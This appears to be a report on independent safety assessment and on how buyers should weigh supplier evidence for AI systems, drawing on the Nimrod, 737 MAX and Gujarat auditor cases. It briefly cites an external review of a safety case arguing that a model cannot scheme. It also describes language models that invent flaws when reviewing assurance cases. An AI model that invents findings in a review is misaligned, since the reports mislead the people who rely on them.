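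External assessors have a version of the same problem, because the company they assess usually pays them. In *Measurement + Control*, a 2013 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Bertrand Ricque argued that nobody pays for results that contradict their own interests, so commercial review is always biased. Another engineer replied that a safety manager often commissions the review, which gives reviewers a reason to find problems, to show they are worth their fee. Both were speaking from experience, but researchers have since run experiments on auditors to measure the effect of who pays them.

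The word "independence" covers five conditions: who pays the assessor, whether the assessor helped to build the system or advised on it, whether they understand machine learning, whether they can see the data and question the people involved, and whether they can stop a release. An assessor can meet one of these conditions and fail another. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that IEEE 1012, a standard on checking software, already separates technical, managerial and financial independence.

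The sources disagree most about an assessor's prior involvement. Koopman holds that consultants may either prepare a company for an assessment or carry it out, but that a team which does both loses its independence. *What is Independent Safety Assessment (ISA)?* (2011), by the IET-supported ISA Working Group, allows an assessor to give generic guidance, especially early in a project. The two positions are compatible if the guidance stays generic. An assessor can tell the stroke tool's supplier that its evidence must cover scanner faults and still judge the result, but one who writes the analysis of those faults will later be assessing their own work. ABB's procedure makes this separation less clear by requiring the assessment team to include the lead engineer of the project under assessment, who can explain the design but also has the most reason to defend it.

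It is harder to establish whether an assessor is competent in machine learning than to establish whom they report to. Koopman suggests looking at who sits on a robotaxi company's technical review board, and worries about boards whose members know system safety well but have only shallow knowledge of machine learning. For the stroke tool, an assessor with a background in hospital software might check the test report line by line and never ask whether the training and test sets included scans from the same patient. This overlap would inflate the detection rate, but the report could still look orderly. UL 4600 requires a company to disclose why it considers a reviewer competent. The ISA Working Group's *ISA WG Webinar 1* acknowledges that nobody in Britain regulates independent safety assessors as a profession, although some industries run their own registers.

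The IEC's draft of IEC 61508 entitles the assessor to see all relevant information and equipment and to speak to everyone involved at any stage. These rights apply only against the company that commissions the assessment, so they don't give a customer's assessor access to the supplier's information or staff. UL 4600 likewise doesn't require a developer to show its safety case to anyone outside the company. A hospital that hires its own expert to examine a standalone stroke tool may therefore have an assessor who isn't paid by the supplier but can't see the supplier's risk file.

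Assessors also differ in how much power they have. Under IEC 61508, the assessor recommends acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection, and someone else decides. In British defence projects, the project team has been able to overrule its safety assessor because the team is responsible for safety. Koopman asks whether a negative opinion acts as a veto, as a list of things to fix before launch, or as advice that managers regularly ignore, and whether anyone records the opinion. When UL 4600 first appeared in 2020, Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* quoted him as saying that only "the people in the room" know about the assessor's approval.

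An approval is weaker evidence for a buyer if the maker can secretly replace an assessor who refuses. Suppose an assessor approves a sound system with probability 0.95 and an unsound one with probability 0.30 (the figures are invented). One approval then has a likelihood ratio of about 3.2. But if the maker can try up to three assessors whose judgements are independent, an unsound system obtains an approval with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The ratio falls to about 1.5, even though each assessor is as careful as before. A buyer should therefore ask whether any earlier assessor declined to approve the product.

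### The argument that independence costs knowledge

In October 2020, Britain's independent safety assessors (ISAs) held an online debate titled "Is independence an overrated virtue?". One participant, who had worked on the same system for 20 years, worried that the only really competent people were somewhere in the supply chain, and asked how to use their competence without a conflict of interest. The ISA Working Group replied in writing that contracts can provide for such support and protect independence, but that this involves trade-offs.

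The worry is reasonable, because the people who build a system know which tests they abandoned, which component they never fully trusted and which assumption they made to meet a deadline. An outsider learns these things only by asking the right question. Distance from the builders can also cut safety work off from design altogether. The engineer who answered Ricque described an organisation that had confused independent review with independent safety analysis. It was proud that the people who analysed the design for hazards had nothing to do with the people who built it, but this separation meant that the analysis could not make the system any safer.

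Distance from the supplier also doesn't guarantee that an assessor will make different mistakes. *Who Verifies the Builder?* cites an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers independently write versions of the same program and found that the versions tended to fail on the same inputs. An assessor who was trained in the same methods and reads the same textbooks on testing classifiers as the supplier's engineers may well overlook what they overlooked.

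An assessor of an unsafe system objects only if they see the telling evidence, recognise what it means and report it. Suppose the probabilities of these three steps are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 for an insider, and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.95 for an outsider (these numbers are also invented). The insider then objects 36% of the time and the outsider 29%, so the insider is the better assessor, even though they report only half of the problems they recognise.

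But approval from either is weak evidence. If both would approve a safe system 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio of an approval is 1.5 for the insider and 1.3 for the outsider. An assessor with the insider's access and understanding and the outsider's freedom to speak would object to an unsafe system 68% of the time, and their approval would have a ratio of 3.0. The ratio is the same whether the company opens its files to a skilled outsider or protects an insider's job and pay.

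The critics of independence are therefore right that distance alone can make an assessor worse, and Koopman's definition already addresses this by requiring competence. The remaining disagreement is over whether it is easier to give an outsider the necessary knowledge or an insider the necessary independence. A contract can oblige a supplier to hand over data, and an outsider can hire a specialist in machine learning, but it is much harder to make an employee indifferent to their employer's future. Koopman's argument is stronger where the outsider can get real access. Where trade secrecy or the novelty of the system prevents that, a well-protected insider may see more. Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, allows for insiders of this kind. In its guidance on how operators provide independent challenge within their own organisations, it expects each operator to show why its arrangement is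 appropriate.

### The Nimrod: an independent adviser who did not read the reports

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had drawn up the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, and QinetiQ, a separate defence company, was the independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had been the best opportunity to discover the design flaws that led to the fire, and that all three organisations had wasted it.

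BAE Systems presented its work on the safety case as complete, although it had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ was well placed to object because it had not written the safety case, knew military aircraft, and attended the meetings at which the project team accepted the work. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ never clarified its role, sent a poorly briefed representative to a crucial meeting, and supported the sign-off without having read BAE Systems' reports. He called its approach lax and compliant.

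On paper, QinetiQ was more separate from the safety case's author than most of the rules in the table require. But it approved reports it had not read, and such an approval has a likelihood ratio of 1, just like a verdict copied from the supplier. Working for a different company gave QinetiQ no motive to read the reports. Its client, the project team, wanted the safety case finished, and Haddon-Cave found that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. QinetiQ and the author shared that assumption.

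Haddon-Cave recommended that safety cases be shorter, easier to understand and "home-grown", which is closer to the argument about knowledge than to a demand for more distance from the people who know the equipment. The profession also revised its rules, and the ISA Working Group's *Code of Practice for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2012) records changes made after a review against his report.

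The Nimrod case suggests an easy test for buyers. An assessor who has done the work can name the documents they read, the questions they asked and at least one thing the supplier changed or conceded as a result. A certificate without such a record could have come from an assessor who did nothing.

### The 737 MAX: regulators' work in the maker's hands

The Boeing 737 MAX failed under almost the opposite arrangement. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor wrongly indicated that it was too high. Bloomfield and Rushby regard the crashes as an egregious failure to deal with the hazard of one faulty sensor. The ISA Working Group adds that ordinary safety analysis could have identified the danger, and that neither aircraft had the optional warning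 for disagreement between the sensors.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, who checked compliance on its behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. These employees had knowledge that outsiders lack. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in its final report of September 2020 that some of the delegated employees knew of this result but did not tell the FAA.

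The committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the delegated employees who responded, 39% reported undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey can't establish that pressure caused any particular omission, and the employees who felt the most pressure may have been the most likely to answer. But it shows that the fear in Koopman's imagined example was common among people whose formal duty was to the regulator.

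The FAA had the reverse problem, because it could refuse to certify the aircraft but did not know enough to do so. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that the agency knew too little about how MCAS worked, because information reached it in fragments, and that the office overseeing Boeing had too few experienced specialists. In terms of the earlier calculation, the delegated employees were well placed to see a problem but poorly placed to report it, and the reverse was true of the FAA. Together they covered all three steps on paper, but the finding had to pass from the employees to the FAA, and it did not.

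Opinion on delegation remained divided. A committee appointed by the US Department of Transportation reported in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective and should continue, since no agency could easily employ enough specialists to replace it. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individuals who do the work and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with them. Both changes protect insiders' freedom to speak while still making use of their knowledge.

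The rules on independent verification in DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, would not have been enough to prevent the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify software against its requirements, and that the failures lie in the requirements and the hazard analysis behind them. An independent tester who checked the flight-control software involved, MCAS, against its specification would find that it complied. In the same way, a supplier of an AI system can truthfully advertise independent testing when nobody independent has checked whether the tests cover the right dangers.

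### When the supplier runs the inspection laboratory

Some AI suppliers now run accredited inspection bodies. NVIDIA, whose chips and software many carmakers use for automated driving, announced in 2025 that the American accreditation body ANAB had accredited its AI systems inspection laboratory under ISO/IEC 17020. The laboratory inspects the functional safety, cybersecurity and AI safety of partners' products, including sensors and vehicle systems, when they are used with NVIDIA's platform.

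The three types of inspection body differ in how independent they are. NVIDIA's laboratory serves outside companies, so it does not fit type B. It cannot be type A when the inspected item includes NVIDIA's own platform, because NVIDIA is then one of the item's suppliers. That leaves type C, the least independent of the three. Accreditation still has value because an outside body has checked the laboratory's competence and procedures. The laboratory's engineers also probably understand the platform better than any rival inspector would.

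The independence of NVIDIA's laboratory depends on the claim being assessed. When it checks whether a partner's camera works correctly with NVIDIA's computer, it is judging a product it did not build and can fail, although NVIDIA gains commercially when more products join its platform. If it assessed whether the computer and its software are safe, the inspectors would be judging their own employer's product. The laboratory would then meet the conditions on competence and access but fail the one on pay, and Koopman's definition would exclude it. A carmaker could reasonably accept the laboratory's report on the camera and have someone else assess the computer.

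### What European law asks of notified bodies

Article 31 of the EU AI Act sets stricter terms for notified bodies, the external organisations that national authorities designate to assess products before sale. A notified body must be independent of the provider of the AI system it assesses, of any other business with an economic interest in that system, and of the provider's competitors. A laboratory owned by NVIDIA, for example, could not qualify to assess products made by NVIDIA or its competitors. A notified body's managers and assessors may not take part in the design, development, marketing or use of high-risk AI systems, or offer consultancy that would compromise their judgement.

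The Act also covers conditions that most of the older standards specify only loosely. A notified body must have permanent access to staff with knowledge of AI and data. According to *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026), a notified body examining a system's technical documentation can obtain the data sets, demand further evidence, gain access to the model, and require retraining if the data prove inadequate. Where the law requires a notified body's certificate, the provider cannot sell the system without it. The provider normally still pays the fee, but it must declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body, and notified bodies must tell one another about refusals. These two rules make it harder for a provider to try one assessor after another until one approves.

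However, for most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system without a notified body. Outside assessment applies mainly to some biometric systems and to AI in products whose own safety laws already require it, such as machinery. Locherer and colleagues explain that the separate Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires a notified body to assess safety components that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour", a term that neither it nor the Act defines.

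The AI Act's rules on notified bodies have applied since August 2025, but the duties those bodies will check take effect later. The original dates were August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Amendments agreed in 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

The delay gives authorities time to find enough assessors, which may be difficult. Locherer and colleagues mention a possible shortage of notified bodies for safety-related AI, and say that these bodies have not yet accepted any concrete method for assessing such systems. The independence requirements also reduce the supply, because engineers who currently develop high-risk AI, and know most about how it fails, cannot also assess it for a notified body. They would have to leave that work first, and their knowledge of current systems would then gradually become outdated.

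## Experiments on auditors and on reviewers of safety arguments

Even under the EU AI Act, the provider of an AI system normally pays the body that assesses it. Economists have measured how much such an arrangement can distort the findings of factory pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial run with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

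### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire and pay an outside auditor. For the plants in the trial, the auditor was a private firm whose staff visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and boiler smoke, and reported to the regulator. The auditors appeared independent because they worked for separate companies, needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

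In practice, plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. A proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but plants paid about 24,000 for an audit on average, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and gave them only a cursory review.

The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two regions, most of them textile factories. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

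- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the readings, typically within two weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the re-checks.

Near the end, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants audited under the old system. Auditors had reported about 85% of readings at these plants as within the legal limit, but only 56% of the re-checks were, so about 29% of readings were falsely reported as compliant. The false readings also tended to fall just below the limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported 73% of plants as between three quarters of the limit and the limit, but the re-checks found only 19% in that range.

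The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. If we assume, generously, that auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation, they passed about 65% of the readings that were really over the limit under the old system and about 14% under the new one. A report that a reading was within the limit therefore had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5 under the old system and about 7 under the new one.

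Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often under the new one, so better auditors do not explain the improvement. This supports Koopman's view that an assessor's incentives matter more than which company employs them.

The new system also led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. The reduction came mainly from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, mostly for plants far over the limit, so these plants risked the most from an honest report. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few plants under the old system had extremely high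 readings. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they introduced it for all the auditors in the new system at once. They also argue that the changes depend on each other, because an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings if there were no re-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in business if auditors weren't assigned at random.

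### What carries over to AI assessors

The Gujarat system is easiest to apply to claims that someone can measure again. A regulator could randomly assign a laboratory to test the stroke tool's detection rate and pay it from a levy on suppliers. The regulator could also have a second laboratory repeat some of the tests on new scans, so the first would risk being caught if it inflated its results.

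A verdict on a safety argument is much harder to re-check. One assessor may accept the supplier's claim that its archive resembles the hospital's patients, and another may reject it. Further data might settle that dispute, but no instrument can measure whether the whole argument is good enough. A regulator that paid a bonus for accuracy would therefore be rewarding agreement between assessors, and both would have a reason to give the conventional answer.

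Random assignment also needs enough interchangeable assessors. In the first year of the trial, 42 audit firms worked in Gujarat, and each visit took about a day. An assessor may need months to understand a new AI system, and few people are qualified to assess one. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where auditors must first learn a client's business. Payment from a central fund is easier to copy than random assignment, although the trial can't show how much it would achieve alone.

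### Do human reviewers agree?

Experiments on people who review assurance cases are few and small. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analyses ratings that two safety experts gave in an earlier study. A language model had written 171 objections to two industrial assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at CERN. The experts gave each objection three marks from 0 to 2, for how well it described a flaw, located it in the case and explained why it mattered.

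Rohlinger and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. The results ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. The lowest figure understates the experts' agreement. They gave the same mark to 42 of 75 explanations, but kappa was low because both gave top marks so often that chance alone would have produced about as many matches. Even the highest figure shows only moderate agreement, and judging whether an objection is good is a large part of a reviewer's job.

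Reviewers also give different answers when they repeat the same assessment. Cyra and Górski (2011), in *Support for Argument Structures Review and Assessment*, asked 31 final-year master's students to assess five small structured arguments. The students were told how strong each premise was, then judged the conclusion by choosing one of four verdicts, from "acceptable" to "rejectable", and one of six levels of confidence. They did this 50 times with different premise strengths, then repeated ten of the judgements. On the repeats, their confidence typically changed by about one level and their verdict by somewhat less than one step.

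Cyra and Górski used only 24 of the 31 questionnaires. They dropped the rest because students had cheated, left answers out or given answers that made no sense. Removing the senseless answers may have made the group look more consistent. The students were also beginners, with two hours of teaching on such arguments, but their task was easier than a real review because they didn't have to judge any evidence.

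Neither study planted flaws in a case to see how many the reviewers would find, and neither compared notations or review methods. The best evidence on method comes from *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026), which reports interviews with 19 practitioners. All of them used peer review, and one said that their organisation relied on it "probably more" than they were comfortable with. Only five described checking systematically whether each step of an argument followed from the one below.

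Twelve of the practitioners had used defeaters, the explicit doubts that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend writing into a case. One said that when their organisation first tried this, it found about 25 problems that it had not seen before. There was no comparison group, so a second review by the old method might have found some of the same problems.

How reviewers work together could also matter. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), an earlier paper on the same interviews, one participant called a big open discussion between reviewers and authors the best way to gain confidence. Discussion can correct misunderstandings, but it also lets the first confident speaker influence everyone else, so reviewers who agree afterwards may not have formed their opinions independently. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the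 six reviewers avoided this influence at the start by reading the case and noting their concerns separately.

Better experiments need arguments whose conclusions are known to be true or false. Ought (2020), a research organisation, designed one around film reviews. An expert reads a whole review and writes a claim about it that is either at least 90% likely or at most 10% likely to be true. The expert then builds a structured argument for the claim from quotations, and a second expert adds quotations against it. Researchers can therefore check whether people who judge the argument are right. The same approach could work for safety if researchers secretly introduced flaws into a sound safety case.

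Real safety arguments with recorded doubts are harder to obtain. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) covers only six, even though it combines a search of two decades of publications with the researchers' own arguments for small drones.

### Language models as reviewers

Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, asked four language models to review four published assurance cases. The cases covered a driver-assistance system that manages lanes, the part of Baidu's self-driving software that predicts how other road users will move, a pump that gives patients pain relief, and a messaging server. The models had to apply four criteria from the standard for Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing assurance cases as diagrams:

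- whether the links between claims and evidence are clear
- whether the structure is free of errors
- whether the case is complete and unambiguous
- whether the argument withstands criticism

The researchers tried three kinds of instruction: a plain request, a step-by-step procedure, and the same procedure with a worked example. They ran every combination five times, which produced 960 reviews. Each review scored the case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). The models' average scores were all between 2.5 and 3.75, but their agreement on individual reviews was close to chance, with kappa values from −0.16 to 0.15.

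One of the researchers then rated all 960 reviews, using guidelines agreed with a colleague. These are the average ratings when the models had both the procedure and the worked example, with 1 the best possible and 5 the worst:

| Model | Informative | Coherent (free of invented content) | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
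| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

All four models wrote detailed, specific reviews, but the reviews were only moderately useful, and a buyer who judged them by their detail would overestimate their reliability.

This study is the closest of these to a test with planted flaws, because two of its cases had known defects. The pump's case used the same label for an unsupported claim about giving too much of the drug and a supported claim about giving too little. DeepSeek-R1 correctly flagged the first claim as unsupported, but Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged both. All four models sometimes invented problems, missed unsupported claims or failed to list every duplicated label. They also criticised the cases for relying on outside documents that the researchers had not given the models.

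Yu and colleagues had no agreed correct review to compare with, so the ratings depend heavily on one person's judgement. Some of the cases may also have been in the models' training data, which could have made the task easier. But all four models are old, and current ones would probably make fewer of these mistakes. The study is therefore a poor guide to how well today's models review assurance cases, though it raises a question about independence that improving the models would not necessarily resolve.

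### When one model reviews another model's case

Language models can also write assurance cases, and *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) warns that readers may struggle to tell these from human work. A supplier could have one model write the safety case for its stroke tool and another review it. If both models learned from the same textbooks and published cases, they might overlook the same hazard. Two models from one company probably have even more in common, because the company is likely to have reused data and training methods.

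The low agreement between Yu and colleagues' models does not show that they make different mistakes, because reviewers can give different scores and still miss the same flaw. All four models missed some unsupported claims. Yu and colleagues list the kinds of failure but do not show how often the models missed the same claim, which determines how much confidence a second model adds.

A model reviewer also makes it easier for a supplier to repeat a review until it gets an approval to show a buyer. If a model, like the assessors in the earlier invented example, approves an unsound case 30% of the time, ten independent runs give the supplier a 97% chance of at least one approval. The supplier can also change the instructions. When GPT-4.1 checked the same four cases for structural errors, its average score was 2.70 with the plain request and 3.45 with the step-by-step procedure. Buyers should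 therefore run the review themselves, or at least fix the model, the instructions and the number of runs in advance.

When a model approves a safety case written by a model from the same maker, the approval is best treated as a check for slips, not as corroboration. An objection is more useful because a person can check it against the case, no matter who raised it. For example, anyone reading the pump's safety case could see that Gemini was wrong about the second claim and that DeepSeek was right about the first.

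A model from a different maker might offer real corroboration, but the supplier would have to show that its errors differ from the first model's. The supplier could, for example, plant flaws in sound cases, give the cases to both models, and count how many of the flaws missed by the first model are found by the second. If the second model finds a much smaller share of these than of all the planted flaws, the two models tend to miss the same things, as the weaker stroke tools and the radiologist did in Stockholm.

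## How buyers weigh supplier evidence

Few buyers review a complete safety argument. A carmaker that buys a camera, or a hospital that buys a stroke tool, usually gets a manual, a certificate and some test results with the product, and has to decide how far to rely on them. Industries that have bought safety-critical parts for decades have rules for this decision, which differ mainly in how much the buyer is expected to check.

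### Car parts designed for an imagined vehicle

A company that makes a radar, or a program for recognising pedestrians, often starts work before it has a customer. ISO 26262, the car safety standard, allows it to develop the product as a "safety element out of context", a part designed without a particular vehicle in mind. The supplier has to write down what it assumes about the vehicle, for example that the car never exceeds 130 km/h, that a second sensor covers the same area, and that the brakes respond within a fifth of a second. It then has to show that the part is safe if those assumptions hold.

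The carmaker must compare each of the supplier's assumptions with the real vehicle. If one is false, either the vehicle or the part has to change, and the two companies must work out which of the supplier's tests still count. Good evidence can be irrelevant, as when a supplier tested a camera behind a car's windscreen and the buyer wants it on the roof of a lorry. With AI, the supplier may also not know all of its own assumptions. A network trained on Californian roads depends on what Californian road markings look like, even if nobody wrote that down.

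When a supplier develops a part for a specific carmaker, ISO 26262 requires a development interface agreement. This names a safety manager on each side, divides the safety tasks between the companies, and lists the documents each will give the other. The carmaker must also judge whether the supplier can do the work. The best time for a carmaker to ask for raw test results is while negotiating this agreement, because the supplier has little reason to provide them later if it hasn't promised to.

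ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends these rules to AI. According to Sina's *ISO/PAS 8800道路车辆安全与人工智能认证* (2026), it covers safety-related electronic systems that use AI in production vehicles other than mopeds. It aims to prevent dangerous behaviour caused by design faults, broken hardware or an AI that is not good enough at its task. A neural network can miss a pedestrian even when nothing in it is broken, so evidence that the part is free of faults is not enough. Under the specification, the developer should also set safety requirements for the AI, document the training and test data, and write an assurance argument. A carmaker can ask for all three and check whether the data cover the places where it will sell the car.

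### Medical software that nobody vouches for

IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, covers components that may come with no safety evidence. It calls them "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP, meaning software that wasn't written for a medical device or whose development records are missing. In the stroke tool, this could be an open-source library for reading image files or a network trained by another organisation.

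The maker of software of unknown provenance (SOUP) has no evidence to offer and may not know that a medical company uses its work, so the duties fall on the device manufacturer. The manufacturer must record the exact version it uses and have a plan for updates. Where a failure could injure someone, it must also state what the component must do and what the component needs in order to run, and check the published bug lists for faults that could cause harm.

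Bug lists are useful for conventional software because another user has often had the same crash. Nobody publishes a comparable list of the scans a pretrained network misreads, so the manufacturer has to find them through its own tests. The hospital may not even know which outside components the tool contains, and the standard gives it no right to ask.

### Nuclear parts and testing after delivery

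US nuclear regulations require more of the buyer. A power plant may use an ordinary commercial part in a safety system only after "dedication", under *§ 21.3 Definitions* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. Someone must first identify the part's critical characteristics, the properties that give reasonable assurance that it will perform its safety function. For a relay, these might include how fast it closes and what voltage it can withstand. The purchaser or a third party then verifies them by inspection, test or analysis after delivery.

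Visits to the supplier's factory and records of past performance may supplement this work. A part does not qualify for dedication if the buyer cannot verify its critical characteristics. The regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), has warned plants against relying on paperwork and considers matching part numbers and reading certificates insufficient to ensure quality. However, the regulations also allow the manufacturer to carry out a dedication, which would leave much of the judgement with the supplier.

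This scheme doesn't suit software well. A plant can quickly measure a relay's closing time, but NRC's *Dedication of Commercial-Grade Digital Instrumentation and Control Items* (2022) explains that a digital device's dependability is hard to verify through testing or inspection alone. Dependability rests heavily on how carefully the supplier developed the device. The buyer's specialists therefore examine the development process, design features such as self-checking, and the operating history. NRC staff accept that this takes a lot of engineering judgement and that different reviewers may reach different results.

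The guide, whose release was announced in November 2022 (Federal Register, 2022), lets a buyer accept a certificate under the electronic safety standard IEC 61508 instead of surveying the supplier's process itself, provided an accredited body issued the certificate. The buyer must still check the certifier periodically, by observing either its accreditation or its certification of a product. This avoids a great deal of duplicated work, but a certifier's mistakes can affect every plant that relies on it.

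It is doubtful whether the shortcut would work for AI. A review described in Nuclear Engineering International found the NRC's guides on buying safety software adequate for AI, though possibly in need of additions. But the certificates follow the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which predates modern machine learning. A certifier could confirm that a supplier tested and documented its code properly without examining how it chose and labelled its training data. Frequent updates would be another problem. In a joint report covered by MeriTalk, American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators called the pace of AI development "somewhat antithetical" to the industry's slow process for making changes.

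### What to ask the stroke tool's supplier

A buyer who followed any of these rules would end up asking a supplier much the same things. Here are the questions for the stroke tool, with invented answers:

| Question | Reassuring answer | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the evidence concern this version, this use and these conditions? | "We tested the release on sale, on emergency scans from scanners like yours" | "We tested an earlier release on a research archive" |
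| Can the hospital see the raw results? | A list of every scan, including those the tool could not process | One detection rate |
| Can someone repeat the test? | The hospital may run the tool on its own scans before it signs | The licence forbids comparisons |
| Who chose the test? | An outside group fixed the scans and the pass mark in advance | The supplier chose both, and may have run other tests |
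| What happens after an update? | Notice, time to retest, and a way back to the old version | New versions install themselves |

Raw results let the hospital recalculate the supplier's figure for its own patients. Suppose the supplier's 1,000 scans contained 800 large bleeds, of which the tool found 784 (98%), and 200 small ones, of which it found 166 (83%), for the total of 950 in the brochure. If half of the hospital's bleeds are small, the tool should find about 90.5% of them. If 60% are small, it should find 89%, and the claim that it flags nine in ten is false for that hospital. The brochure's figure is accurate in both cases, but the hospital needs the detailed results to tell whether the claim holds for its own patients.

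A buyer has the most power to get such answers before it signs a contract. Powell and Oswald (2024), in *AI Assurance for UK National Security*, propose that British security agencies write the duty to share evidence into their contracts, and suggest clauses covering audits, spot-checks and the origin of data. The supplier and the agency would also fill in a "system card", a standard form covering the system's performance, security, supply chain, legal compliance and ethics. A standard form makes gaps easier to see, because any section the supplier skips is left blank. Powell and Oswald warn that the process can become rubber-stamping if the agency's reviewers don't probe hard enough. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, a summary of the same research, acknowledges that suppliers may be reluctant to share everything.

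The buyer needs stronger terms when the model runs on the supplier's computers. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Governing Supply Chains for AI Systems*, the technology executive Kostakis Bouzoukas argues that ordinary supplier reviews assume the buyer decides when a new version goes live and can reproduce a failure itself. With a hosted model, neither may be true. Bouzoukas wants contracts to provide:

- advance notice of changes, and a chance to test them before they reach users
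- a time limit for returning to the previous version
- access to logs, and a way to reproduce failures without depending on the supplier's explanation
- a fallback if the supplier becomes unavailable

Bouzoukas also proposes a test of whether such terms work. Within one business day of a significant change or incident, managers should be able to show what changed, who was affected, and which controls worked or failed.

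Stroke software changes only when the supplier releases a new version, so a hospital could keep a few hundred of its own labelled scans and run every new release on them before switching. It would have to keep the labels private and add new scans from time to time, because a supplier that had the whole set could tune the product to it. The hospital would also need logs that show, when the software fails to flag a bleed, whether it misread the scan or never received it.

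### When the test took place in a simulator

Suppliers of automated driving systems can't wait for every dangerous situation to occur on a real road, so much of their evidence comes from simulation. A simulator can repeat the same near-collision thousands of times with small changes in speed, light and weather. But all of those runs rest on the assumption that the simulator resembles the real world closely enough.

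Suppose a safe system always passes the simulated tests, and an unsafe one always fails them unless a flaw in the simulator hides the danger. If there is a 10% chance of such a flaw, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.1 = 10, whether the supplier runs a thousand scenarios or a billion. Evidence that cut the chance of a flaw to 2% would raise the ratio to 50. A buyer choosing between more simulated kilometres and better evidence that the simulator is realistic should usually choose the evidence.

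Some checks on simulators already exist. ASAM's *The trustworthiness of test environments* explains that ISO 26262 requires companies to qualify the software tools they use to test safety-critical functions. They must specify how they will use each tool and show that it meets the specification. A newer document, ISO/PAS 34506, deals with whole simulators. ISO (2026) lists its publication date as 7 October 2026, and its developers announced it on 5 November. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes it as the first international scheme for qualifying virtual test environments for automated vehicles. It covers how well the simulator performs, how its makers developed it, and how the tester uses it.

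The scheme supports a new United Nations rule, Regulation 185, which requires manufacturers to combine virtual, track and road tests and show that each test environment is credible. Meeting the ISO specification can help with that, but manufacturers must still meet the regulation's own requirements. The specification covers simulators in open-loop use, where the driving system reacts to a fixed scene, and closed-loop use, where the system's actions change the scene. Closed-loop testing is more demanding for the simulator because small errors can build up as the scene unfolds.

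ISO's scheme does not assess individual models within the simulator, such as the camera model, or the driving system's own performance. A supplier with a qualified simulator could therefore still have chosen easy scenarios or modelled headlights in rain poorly. A carmaker should ask separately how the supplier validated its sensor models, and could recreate a few of the simulated scenes on a test track. The best scenes to recreate are those the system only just passed, because a small error in the simulator is most likely to have changed those results. It is too early to know how well the scheme works. Developers helped to write it, including Wayve, a British company that gains if authorities accept more simulated evidence.

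### Should buyers run their own tests?

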